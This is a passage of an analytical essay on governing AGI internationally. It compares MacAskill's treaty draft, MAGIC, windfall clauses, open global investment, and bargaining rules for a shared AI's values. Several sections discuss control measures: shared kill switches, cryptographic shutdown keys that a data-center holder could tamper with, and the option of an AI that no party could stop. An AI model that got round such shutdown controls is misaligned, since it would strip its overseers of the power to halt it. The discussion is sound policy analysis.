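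MacAskill concedes that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the United States would not accept less influence and might then build AGI alone. The plan gives other countries more than they would get in that case.

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that a wider membership would add fairly little. They point out that going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred. They are measuring the diversity of moral views in charge, and a coalition probably does capture much of that. But this doesn't help a Nigerian farmer whose interests differ from those of everyone represented, because she has no more of a vote under the coalition than under a dictator.

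They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. This is some reason to worry about giving every government a vote, though a survey of citizens is weak evidence about how their representatives would vote on an AI's goals.

### Concentrated power

One critic called the plan a world dictatorship because the United States could decide most matters alone and the rest with a small group of allies. MacAskill and Hadshar think that if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become a world government in all but name, able to disarm every other country and stop anyone else from building a competitor. They would rather have several democracies run such a project than one government or a company.

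Their simple model assumes that any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. The risk is then 20% if one leader controls the project, but 0.16% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if four leaders would all have to conspire.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but a war or a wave of populism could affect them all at once. It also assumes that all four must agree. In MacAskill's draft, one leader controls every ordinary decision, so the original 20% applies to those. Having four leaders is a safeguard only for major decisions, and only if the treaty includes the rule about two-thirds of the founders.

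The alternatives to an international project also concentrate power. Its defenders reply that one company might pull far ahead of the others, and that the heads of AI companies may have more in common with one another than the leaders of nine countries do. A national project would probably have fewer outside checks than MacAskill's international one.

Like the original Intelsat agreements, the treaty is temporary. Its members have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. MacAskill and Hadshar think people will design better institutions with more time and AI to help them. But if superintelligence follows AGI within a year or two, the temporary arrangement will still be in force when it arrives. Members would then renegotiate after one of them had held most of the votes throughout the period that mattered. In 1971 America's partners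 could bargain for a lower American share because they were catching up. Nobody could count on the other members catching up in the case of superintelligence. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the talks fail.

MacAskill has also grown less sure that the project is a good idea at all, because he now thinks a sudden leap in AI software would be less dramatic and is more hopeful that the profit motive will lead companies to solve alignment. A summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes the plan mainly as a safer alternative to an American project, not necessarily as the ideal.

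### Leaving China out

China is not a founder because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China could still join as an ordinary member, and the draft leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that easier.

The terms would be hard for China to accept because it would have to give up independent frontier training and let an American-led majority decide how the project ran. Even if China bought all 23 percentage points of equity on sale, those and its part of the reserved shares would give it only about 24%, and it would need a third to block a change to the AI's goals. Baruch made Stalin's government a similar offer in 1946, when he asked it to submit to an authority with no veto and a likely American majority.

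If China stayed out and kept training large models, the project would cut it off from AI-related trade. MacAskill lists racing and conflict as possible results of China's absence, and hopes that larger training runs and control of the chip supply would keep the project far enough ahead to slow down safely. That depends on the size of the lead, which Finke put at seven months in 2026. A rival that expected to lose everything might also attack the data centers or steal the weights, so the benefits for countries in good standing are partly meant to discourage this.

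The allies could also develop AI without the United States. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could produce competitive frontier models within a few years by pooling their computing capacity. MacAskill sees such a project mainly as a threat the allies could use in negotiations, and compares it to Airbus, which European countries founded partly to avoid an American monopoly on airliners. Running their own project would give the allies more control over an AI's goals than 15% of the votes would, but it would add a competitor to the race.

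### A single laboratory for the world

An earlier plan would have included China from the start. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory as the only one legally allowed to develop advanced AI. All countries could join, and members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere else, the same limit MIRI later chose. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, pairs the laboratory with a global cap on computing.

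MAGIC would be much more cautious than MacAskill's project. Its researchers would first try to build models that they could prove safe and that were no more capable than existing ones. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable models. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for new ideas. They would begin with narrow scientific tools, such as systems for finding medicines, because the project could give the results to every member at almost no cost.

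The laboratory would have no connection to the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison if they revealed secrets. The laboratory would vet research before sharing it, even with member countries, because a method for making small models safer might also make large ones more powerful.

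Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that openness to all countries conflicts with this secrecy. They would let every country join the ban and share the benefits, but only a few take part in the most advanced research. China or Brazil could therefore be a full member and still not know what the laboratory was building. The proposal also has no voting rule and doesn't specify who would choose the AI's goals, a question MacAskill's draft tries to answer.

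A critic of the companion paper objected to exempting any laboratory from the ban, because if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory doesn't either, however well guarded it is. MAGIC would address this by building nothing more capable until it had proof of safety. But no universal procedure can supply that proof for a highly expressive AGI, so the laboratory would either wait indefinitely or accept weaker evidence under pressure from members who wanted results.

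A 2026 extension of MAGIC is meant to keep such a body from becoming too powerful. An international organization would hold most of the world's advanced computing capacity in a few monitored sites, watch how people used its AI systems, and eventually give countries quotas based on their population and needs. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computers or pause development against the organization's wishes. The data centers would be in remote places, so that a country could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

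This reverses the balance of power in MacAskill's draft, where a majority directs the project and the minority's switches are a minor addition that the United States might refuse. Under a 30% rule, a group of smaller countries could stop an AI whose goals they disliked, even if they couldn't choose its goals. A hostile group could also use the rule to block the project until its demands were met.

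Starting such a system would be dangerous. Under the proposal, European countries would announce in advance which AI developments they would respond to, with measures escalating from trade restrictions to missile strikes on data centers. The aim is to press the United States and China to cooperate. The proposal leaves open whether this approach would do more good than harm. Threatening a nuclear power over its most valuable technology could start the war that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

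## Offers to countries that do not build advanced AI

Most countries are more likely to be offered money, computing time, shares or access to AI models than a vote on a superintelligent system's goals or the power to shut down its data centers. These offers usually require a country to support the rules and not build advanced AI itself. MacAskill's proposal to give equity to countries in good standing is one example.

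*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one argument for sharing the benefits of AI, which is that everyone bears some of the risk and should therefore get some of the benefit. It adds that many international agreements work more like deals. The Nagoya Protocol, for example, is roughly a payment for genetic resources. A country that receives benefits through a deal may lose them once the other side no longer needs what it was paying for.

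### What can be shared

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three motives for sharing AI's benefits. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI on their own terms. The leading states mostly want allies, customers and support for their rules. These aims can conflict. For example, requiring a recipient to use only the giver's cloud services would help the giver but make the recipient more dependent.

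| What is shared | What the recipient gains | What it can be denied later | What danger it might spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Freedom to spend it on anything | Future payments | Little, unless it buys chips |
| Access to models | A finished system it couldn't afford to build | Any model on the holder's servers | Help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Computing capacity | The means to run or train its own models | Cloud time, or replacement chips | Unsafe training by more developers |
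| Ownership | Income and perhaps votes | Dividends, or the shares themselves | Little, unless owners see technical data |

Money is the most flexible offer, but rich countries have a poor record of giving it. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income for foreign aid.

Access to models is cheaper to give, though many people still couldn't use it. About a third of the world lacks reliable internet. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost $18 a month in early 2025, or 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, so cost may matter less than the power of whoever controls the models to cut a country off. In January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all excluded Russia, Iran, Syria, Belarus, China and North Korea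 from access to their models.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would buy or develop AI systems and supply them to underserved countries. A country would then depend on the body's members instead of one company. A country that downloaded a model's weights would not depend on anyone, because nobody could take them back. This also makes weights the riskiest thing to share if the model turns out to be dangerous.

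Donated computing capacity lets a country build models for its own languages, crops and diseases, if it has the engineers. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly staying there in 2022. A provider can cut off cloud computing at any time, while chips in the recipient's own buildings keep working until they wear out. Cloud providers could also check that nobody was using the donated capacity to train a high-risk model, but that oversight would take away some of the independence the donation was meant to provide.

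Sharing know-how could even make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing narrows the gap between the leader and a laggard, and the laggard then decides it can win after all.

Offers can also become threats. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan that would require states certified as following safety standards to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could impose new trade controls on technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease those controls in exchange for obedience.

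### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits they earn, and that they make this promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning that much. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper's illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax.

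| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Portion the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Shared equally among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each, which is a few weeks' income for someone in extreme poverty but wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

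The pledge has a low expected cost if a company signs it early. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060 and would then pay $488 billion a year forever. They estimated the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The 10% discount rate they use actually gives a figure closer to $1 billion, which a big technology company could still afford. They argue that American law would allow the pledge because courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company makes it.

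That reasoning is much harder to apply to a leading AI company now. If the company had a 20% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the expected cost of the pledge would be roughly $400 billion.

Another weakness of the brackets is that they apply to each company separately. Ten companies that each earned $500 billion would together owe about $23 billion on the same $5 trillion of profit. This could happen through competition, or because one company split itself up. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. They think careful drafting could prevent some of this, but could not stop a company from ignoring its contract.

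Some critics would rather tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they point out that the clause needs the consent of only a few companies and could send money abroad. The second advantage matters most to Ethiopia, since the revenue from an American tax would go to the American government, which might not share any of it.

Windfall clauses, which would commit AI companies to share profits above a threshold, have made little progress. OpenAI came closest, with a structure that capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was planning to abandon the cap to attract investors, and no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that forced it to share such profits. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, long before it had a windfall to share, and the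 nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting the whole world buy shares in the companies that build AGI (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). Individuals, pension funds and governments could invest, including those of rival powers, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom says he doesn't hold the idea with great conviction. Its main appeal is that it resembles the current system, in which people in many countries own shares in Alphabet and Meta.

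He prefers it to three other models, including a national project like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. A national project would shut out the 95.8% of people who aren't American, need huge public funding and concentrate power in the security services. An international laboratory would be fairer, but it would be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. It also wouldn't prevent rival projects unless a separate treaty banned them.

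An Intelsat for AGI would still need a treaty and a lot of government money. Its shareholders would be states, whereas under Bostrom's plan many rich and well-connected Americans would own part of the company, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. Bostrom concedes that governments might find an Intelsat more legitimate, and that under an Intelsat other countries would be more likely to escape American taxes on their share of the profits.

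One objection is that people without savings can't buy shares. Almost half of the world's wealth belongs to the richest 1%. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, and compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that it is about 0.9 for stock ownership worldwide. It would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Taxes on the profits would spread the money further, and governments or charities could buy shares for the poor.

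This is a good argument against nationalizing AI, but a weaker one against MacAskill's proposal. Assuming each country's citizens share its stake equally, as Bostrom does for the American project, MacAskill's draft would score about 0.6 if countries outside the founding group bought all the shares on sale, and a little over 0.8 if they bought none. Bostrom's case against an Intelsat-style project therefore has to rest on speed and practicality. He thinks more inclusive schemes are possible in principle but unlikely to happen.

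Small shareholders would also have little control. One percent of a $5 trillion company costs $50 billion, more than a third of Kenya's annual output. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. He again replies that poor countries would have even less influence over a national project or a privately held company. Governments could also regulate AI products at home, or sue in American courts if a company had a legal duty to benefit the public and neglected it.

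But owning shares in an AI company doesn't guarantee access to its products. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict sales of the most capable systems for security reasons. A Nigerian pension fund could then collect dividends from a company whose best model nobody in Nigeria was allowed to use.

In the comments on Bostrom's paper, a reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the plan would legitimize a vast windfall for people who had made the world less safe. In reply, someone suggested an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion. But a rate close to 100% would defeat the plan, because investors would see it as confiscation.

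### What governments have offered

China has made the most visible offers. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative promised shared benefits and help with AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. That same month, a conference in Shanghai issued the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which says AI can be an "international public good".

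Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes the organization as an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, with founding members that include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and others signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of them to ratify the agreement and that the organization was not yet fully operating.

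China says its priority is building AI skills and capacity in the Global South. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organization's functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) states that the organization should benefit all humanity, but does not specify how much money, how many chips or what level of access a member could demand. Common standards could help members, but could also make Chinese products the easiest for them to buy. Russia and Iran may have no better offer, because the leading American companies exclude them.

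American offers have mostly been smaller or more selective. In 2024 the State Department's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million, a tenth of what Dennis and colleagues thought a single training run might cost by 2027. The Export-Import Bank financed almost $8 million of AI purchases by other countries between January 2020 and September 2023. The government can also reward countries with access to chips, which are worth far more. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that the United Arab Emirates had won looser limits on AI chips after its support in the Iran conflict.

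The United Nations has proposals for building AI capacity in these countries but little money to fund them. The Secretary-General's 2025 report, *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* ("Innovative voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building"), considers a global AI fund that would rely on donations. It warns that countries without AI skills may end up only using other countries' AI systems or supplying the resources for them.

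None of these offers promises a share of the income from superintelligence. They resemble development aid and export promotion, which can do a lot of good, but recipients would have no claim on the technology if it became the source of most of the world's wealth.

### Why a promise might not hold

A technology holder makes promises while it still needs chips, customers and political support, but most of the payments fall due after it has superintelligence and may need none of these. Suppose Northland promises other countries 5% of its AI income. At first it earns $1 trillion a year and owes $50 billion. It pays, because the other countries could cost it $200 billion by refusing to sell it chip-making machines. Later it earns $20 trillion a year and owes $1 trillion, but its AI systems have designed better machines, so a boycott would cost it only $50 billion, one-twentieth of what it owes.

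Bostrom gives the atomic bomb as an example from the last time one country pulled ahead. Britain helped the United States build it under wartime agreements that promised full cooperation afterwards. In 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Treaties are somewhat firmer than those agreements were, but Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and the other side then has no remedy in American courts.

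Equity is meant to make a promise of shared benefits harder to break, because shares are legally protected property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Domestic shareholders might also resist a seizure that threatened their own shares. However, a government could take or freeze only foreigners' shares, leaving domestic investors no worse off. In 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Bostrom accepts that emergency laws permit such freezes, though courts have often reviewed them or owners have received compensation later.

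Placing data centers abroad gives partners something to seize if Northland defaults. If a fifth of Northland's computing capacity were in their territory, losing it might cost Northland $4 trillion a year, four times what it owed. Unlike a boycott of machines, this threat grows with Northland's income. But Northland could keep its most important work at home, or build enough spare capacity there before defaulting. Data centers abroad also expose model weights to more potential thieves.

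Bostrom describes a version in which partner countries could shut down the data centers without seizing them. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which would shut down if too few arrived. With twelve countries and a minimum of five messages, the data centers would shut down once any eight countries stopped sending them. As with MacAskill's split key, the weakness is that whoever controls the data centers could tamper with the hardware.

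These devices all depend on the holder being unable to overpower its partners. If its AI could disable their armed forces, a court order or a seized data center would do little to constrain it.

Staged transfers rely least on the holder's later goodwill, because a country keeps what it has already received. The windfall clause does this on a small scale by having companies make payments as they approach windfall profits, to show their commitment and test the system. But in the $5 trillion example, only $24 billion of the $488 billion comes from the low bracket. A country that doubted the promise would want a much larger share early, when the holder has less to give. The holder would worry that the country might take the early payments and then start its own AI project, so it would want to pay in installments and check compliance before each one.

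Some forms of aid are useful immediately and hard to take back. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow AI applications for health, farming and public services, which carry little risk of spreading dangerous abilities. For example, Malawi would keep a fiber-optic network even if the country that paid for it later broke its other promises.

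## Whose values a shared AI would serve

A country can receive money, chips and cables without any say in what a superintelligent system does. If one system is supposed to act for everyone, its makers have to decide what it should do when people want different things. They could try to work out what everyone would want on reflection, let governments bargain, divide resources between people with different values, or agree only on what the AI must never do.

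### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal for consulting all of humanity. Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would grant his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent system act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The system would act only where those wishes agree.

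Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a bare majority wouldn't count as agreement, and a weak, confused wish of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, settled wish of 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down instead of guessing. Yudkowsky called these rules provisional and was already revising some of them when he published the proposal.

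The proposal was partly meant to remove the motive to fight over who programs the AI. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda engineers who are clever enough to build the AI and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American doing the same job. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Quran, so they would tell him not to trust his current opinions and to consult everyone on Earth. He would give them the same advice. Both sides can accept this advice because each expects that better-informed people would come to agree with it.

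Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to find out. Agreeing on a method is easiest before anyone knows the result. In theory, the United States and China could sign a treaty on an AI's goals without agreeing on democracy, religion or property.

Governments might still refuse, because the AI would consult a model of their citizens and might conclude that the citizens would want a different government. A reader of the Arbital page also objected that counting everyone equally would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so it seems a poor way to avoid conflict with them.

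Nobody knows how to build such a system either. Yudkowsky now considers it far too hard for a first attempt and suggests it for a second AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate danger. Inspectors could hardly check the result, because they wouldn't know the right answer. If people saw the answer before letting the AI act, they would be tempted to overrule it, as the ancient Greeks might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky suggests letting one person see the answer and approve or reject it, without revealing anything else about it. Under a treaty, governments would presumably disagree about who that person should be.

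### The common good principle

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposed a much simpler rule, the common good principle, which says that developers should build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom favors agreeing early because nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so nobody knows who would lose most by sharing it. But it is hard to get governments to commit while few people take the technology seriously.

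One member of the reading group predicted that everyone would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that the leader would then refuse to share. Countries can agree to share more easily when they don't know who will lead, but most of that uncertainty has since gone. Peru and Kenya know they won't build superintelligence first, although the United States and China can't yet be sure which of them will. A company can also endorse the principle without changing anything it does, because the principle doesn't specify which ideals are widely shared or who decides whether a project serves them.

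Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that everyone who bears the risk should get some of the benefits, even a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They also think most people would rather be certain of control over their own life than have a 10% chance of control over ten people's lives. This preference is a reason to spread power as well as money, but it doesn't show how much of either each person should get.

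### Who is counted

Treaties usually treat states as equals, but Yudkowsky would count people equally. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one vote, India and Tuvalu would each have about 0.5% of the total. If each person had one vote, India would have about 18% and Tuvalu about 0.0001%. MacAskill's draft instead ties votes on the model spec to investment.

Yudkowsky's scheme consults everyone now alive, including infants and tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead, future people and animals because, he argues, people alive now can look after their interests. If people would want to protect animals after thinking hard about it, the AI would protect them. A committed minority might be enough, because few people would care strongly about being able to hurt animals. If people wouldn't want this even on reflection, Yudkowsky thinks including animals from the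 start would have locked in a mistake. People might also regret including animals' own wishes, worked out in the same way.

Yudkowsky admits that the same argument would let the developers count only themselves. If they would decide on reflection to include everyone else, their AI would do it for them. The reply on Arbital is mainly the political one that living people, unlike animals and the dead, can protest or withdraw their support. That is a weak basis for fairness, because infants and isolated tribes can't protest either. Yudkowsky includes them partly because they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes, but so will people who aren't born yet.

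If every digital mind had a vote, a company could outvote humanity by running ten billion copies of an AI. A treaty could protect digital minds without giving them votes, but even that would require countries to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a country that forbade the mistreatment of digital workers could lose business to countries that allowed it.

The people who are counted might also treat the others badly. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 90% of humanity would, even on reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. The suggested safeguard is to let the project's contributors vote on the result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would recalculate, leaving out any part of a person's thinking that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. In an international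 project, most contributors would probably come from the technology holders, who would therefore regain a veto.

### When wishes don't agree

Even well-informed people might want different things. In 2004, Yudkowsky replied that many disputes depend on mistakes about facts, or on impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. Where disagreement remains, the later account recommends that the AI leave the matter alone rather than force an answer. For example, if nearly everyone wants to survive but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

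This works less well for land. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and an AI that stayed out of the dispute would leave each part with whoever holds it now. Staying out would be a decision against a country that wants the border moved.

Researchers at Forethought doubt that reflection will lead everyone to the same values. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes several things that could prevent it. Competition might shape the future more than anyone's choices do, false but catchy ideas might spread, or early decisions might limit what later generations can choose. Forethought's longer paper, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), treats partial agreement combined with trade as the likelier route to a very good future.

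Voting can't always settle what reflection leaves open. Suppose three countries have to choose a priority for the AI.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Growth | Equality | Tradition |
| Country B | Equality | Tradition | Growth |
| Country C | Tradition | Growth | Equality |

Suppose three parties share an AI. Two of them prefer growth to equality, two prefer equality to tradition, and two prefer tradition to growth. Whichever priority the AI adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) mentions such results from voting theory and makes the stronger claim that no single system can serve many parties fairly. Whether that is true depends on how strict the standard of fairness is. Democracies have the same problem and still govern, but their citizens can vote again in a few years.

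### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash published a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. Each side has a fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. The rule chooses the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never chooses a deal when another would make one side better off without making the other worse off, and it treats identical parties alike. Its result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each side's gains, or on options the parties could have chosen but didn't.

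Suppose Northland and Southland have 100 units of future resources to divide. Without a deal, Northland expects 40 and Southland 10, because a race between them would destroy the other 50. If Northland gets *x*, the rule maximizes:

(*x* − 40)(100 − *x* − 10) = (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*)

The product is largest when *x* is halfway between 40 and 90. Northland therefore gets 65 and Southland gets 35, so each gains 25 and the product is 625. An even split would give them gains of 10 and 40, with a product of 400.

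Every additional unit of fallback brings a country half a unit more in the deal.

| Situation | Northland's fallback | Southland's fallback | Northland gets | Southland gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Northland builds more data centers first | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Northland threatens to wreck Southland's economy if talks fail | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Neither country yet knows which will lead | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

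In the last row, each country has an even chance of being the leader, which shows why Bostrom wanted an agreement early. The second row shows what a technology holder can gain by building first and negotiating afterwards.

Defenders of such a rule call it realistic, because no government will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than having no deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) makes a similar point about an AI that two nations would jointly own. If the terms don't attract both nations, they will build separate systems, and it won't matter whose values a shared one should have served.

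But realism only requires that Northland get more than 40 and Southland more than 10. An even split meets that test, so a person can accept that each side must get more than its fallback and still reject Nash's way of choosing among the possible splits. Once Northland's fallback rises above 50, however, it would refuse an even split, so Southland has a strong reason to settle before then.

The objection from justice is that Northland's fallback reflects the chips it owns, not what its people need or deserve. The rule can even penalize need. The example assumes every unit is worth the same to its recipient, but the first few units would matter most to a poor country. If the value of resources to Southland grows with their square root, the rule gives it about 32 units instead of 35, because a party that badly needs a deal will settle for less. The Azerbaijani girl may get nothing, since nobody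 needs her consent.

A country can also lie about its fallback. Critch notes that each party has some reason to exaggerate what it could get alone, so that the other will offer more. For example, a government might hint at a secret model that it doesn't have. Inspections could make such claims easier to check.

The essay *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies Nash's rule to power struggles between groups with different values, including one where the sides have 80% and 20% of the power. Such bargains can go badly wrong when some people want to harm others, as Thomas Cederborg pointed out about a plan whose fallback was a lottery that would make one random person dictator.

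Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others value a good future at 1 and this hell at −100. The lottery gives the others a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of the hell, for an average value of −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so they would give up all the resources to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2023 as more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery.

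### Parties who expect different futures

Bargaining gets more complicated when the parties disagree about what will happen. Andrew Critch's 2017 paper illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet even though neither cares about the color.

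A robot that gave fixed weights to their interests couldn't carry out this bet. With roughly equal weights it would cut every cake in half, and with very unequal weights it would favor the same person every time. Critch proved that the weights must change for the robot's policy to be efficient, meaning that no other policy would help one party without hurting the other. Each party's weight must equal its initial weight times the probability that party gave to what the robot later observed. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge which action would serve that party.

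To prove this, Critch treats the weights as odds in an imaginary coin toss. One outcome means that the world works as Alice believes and the robot should pursue her goals, and the other means the same for Bob. A policy is efficient exactly when it is the best policy for some such coin. The robot never sees how the coin landed, but each observation shifts the odds toward whoever predicted it better, so that person's goals gain weight.

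Suppose countries A and B build an AI together and start with equal weights. A gives some event a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.3.

| | The event occurs | It doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| A's weight times its probability | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B's weight times its probability | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| A's share of the total | 0.45 / 0.60 = **0.75** | 0.05 / 0.40 = **0.125** |
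| B's share of the total | **0.25** | **0.875** |

Both countries like this deal in advance. A expects an average weight of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. B makes the same calculation with its own probabilities and also gets 0.69. Each expects more than half because each thinks the other has misjudged the odds. The shifts can also add up, so if three independent events like this one all occurred, A's weight would rise to 27/28, or about 96%.

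How much a country loses depends on what it wants. If each extra unit of resources matters less to a country than the last (strictly, if the value of resources grows with their logarithm), the AI divides them in proportion to the weights, so A would get either 75 units out of 100 or 12.5. If every unit is worth the same, the AI gives everything to the country with the larger weight.

A government that lost its bet could have good reason to leave. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that openly including such bets could make contracts more attractive, provided the parties still honor them after learning who won. When one country is stronger, a bet may hold only if the weaker country loses it. Suppose A is Northland and could still get 40 units alone. If the event doesn't occur, the deal gives Northland only 12.5, so it should leave. If the event does occur, Southland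 gets 25, which is more than the 10 it could get alone, so it should stay.

The parties could restrict the bets so that neither country ever drops below its fallback. This would be less efficient, but both countries might keep the agreement. They could also build an AI that neither could stop, which would force the loser to accept the result. But that would rule out shared kill switches like those in MacAskill's draft.

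Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes, and that they have finished learning from each other. Governments keep much of their intelligence secret, and might misreport their beliefs to get a better bet. They might also try to cause the event they had bet on, or deny that it had happened. Critch and Russell leave to future work how to handle parties that keep some control over the AI, as any government would want to. Critch's theorem doesn't set the initial weights either. An AI that served only one country would count as efficient, so the parties would still need something like Nash's rule to choose them.

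### Dividing resources between value systems

Groups that can't agree on one set of goals could each get a share of the world's resources to pursue their own values. Plan A would divide the resources of space in roughly this way.

Rapid growth would let a state be generous while giving up a smaller share of its output. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a state so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% might then matter less than whether it gave anything. Similarly, they argue that a planner who cared only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor country but would discourage it in a rich enough one. A small guaranteed share of resources could therefore satisfy much of what a group wanted. The main exceptions are goals that more resources would always advance, such as extending life or creating as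 many happy beings as possible.

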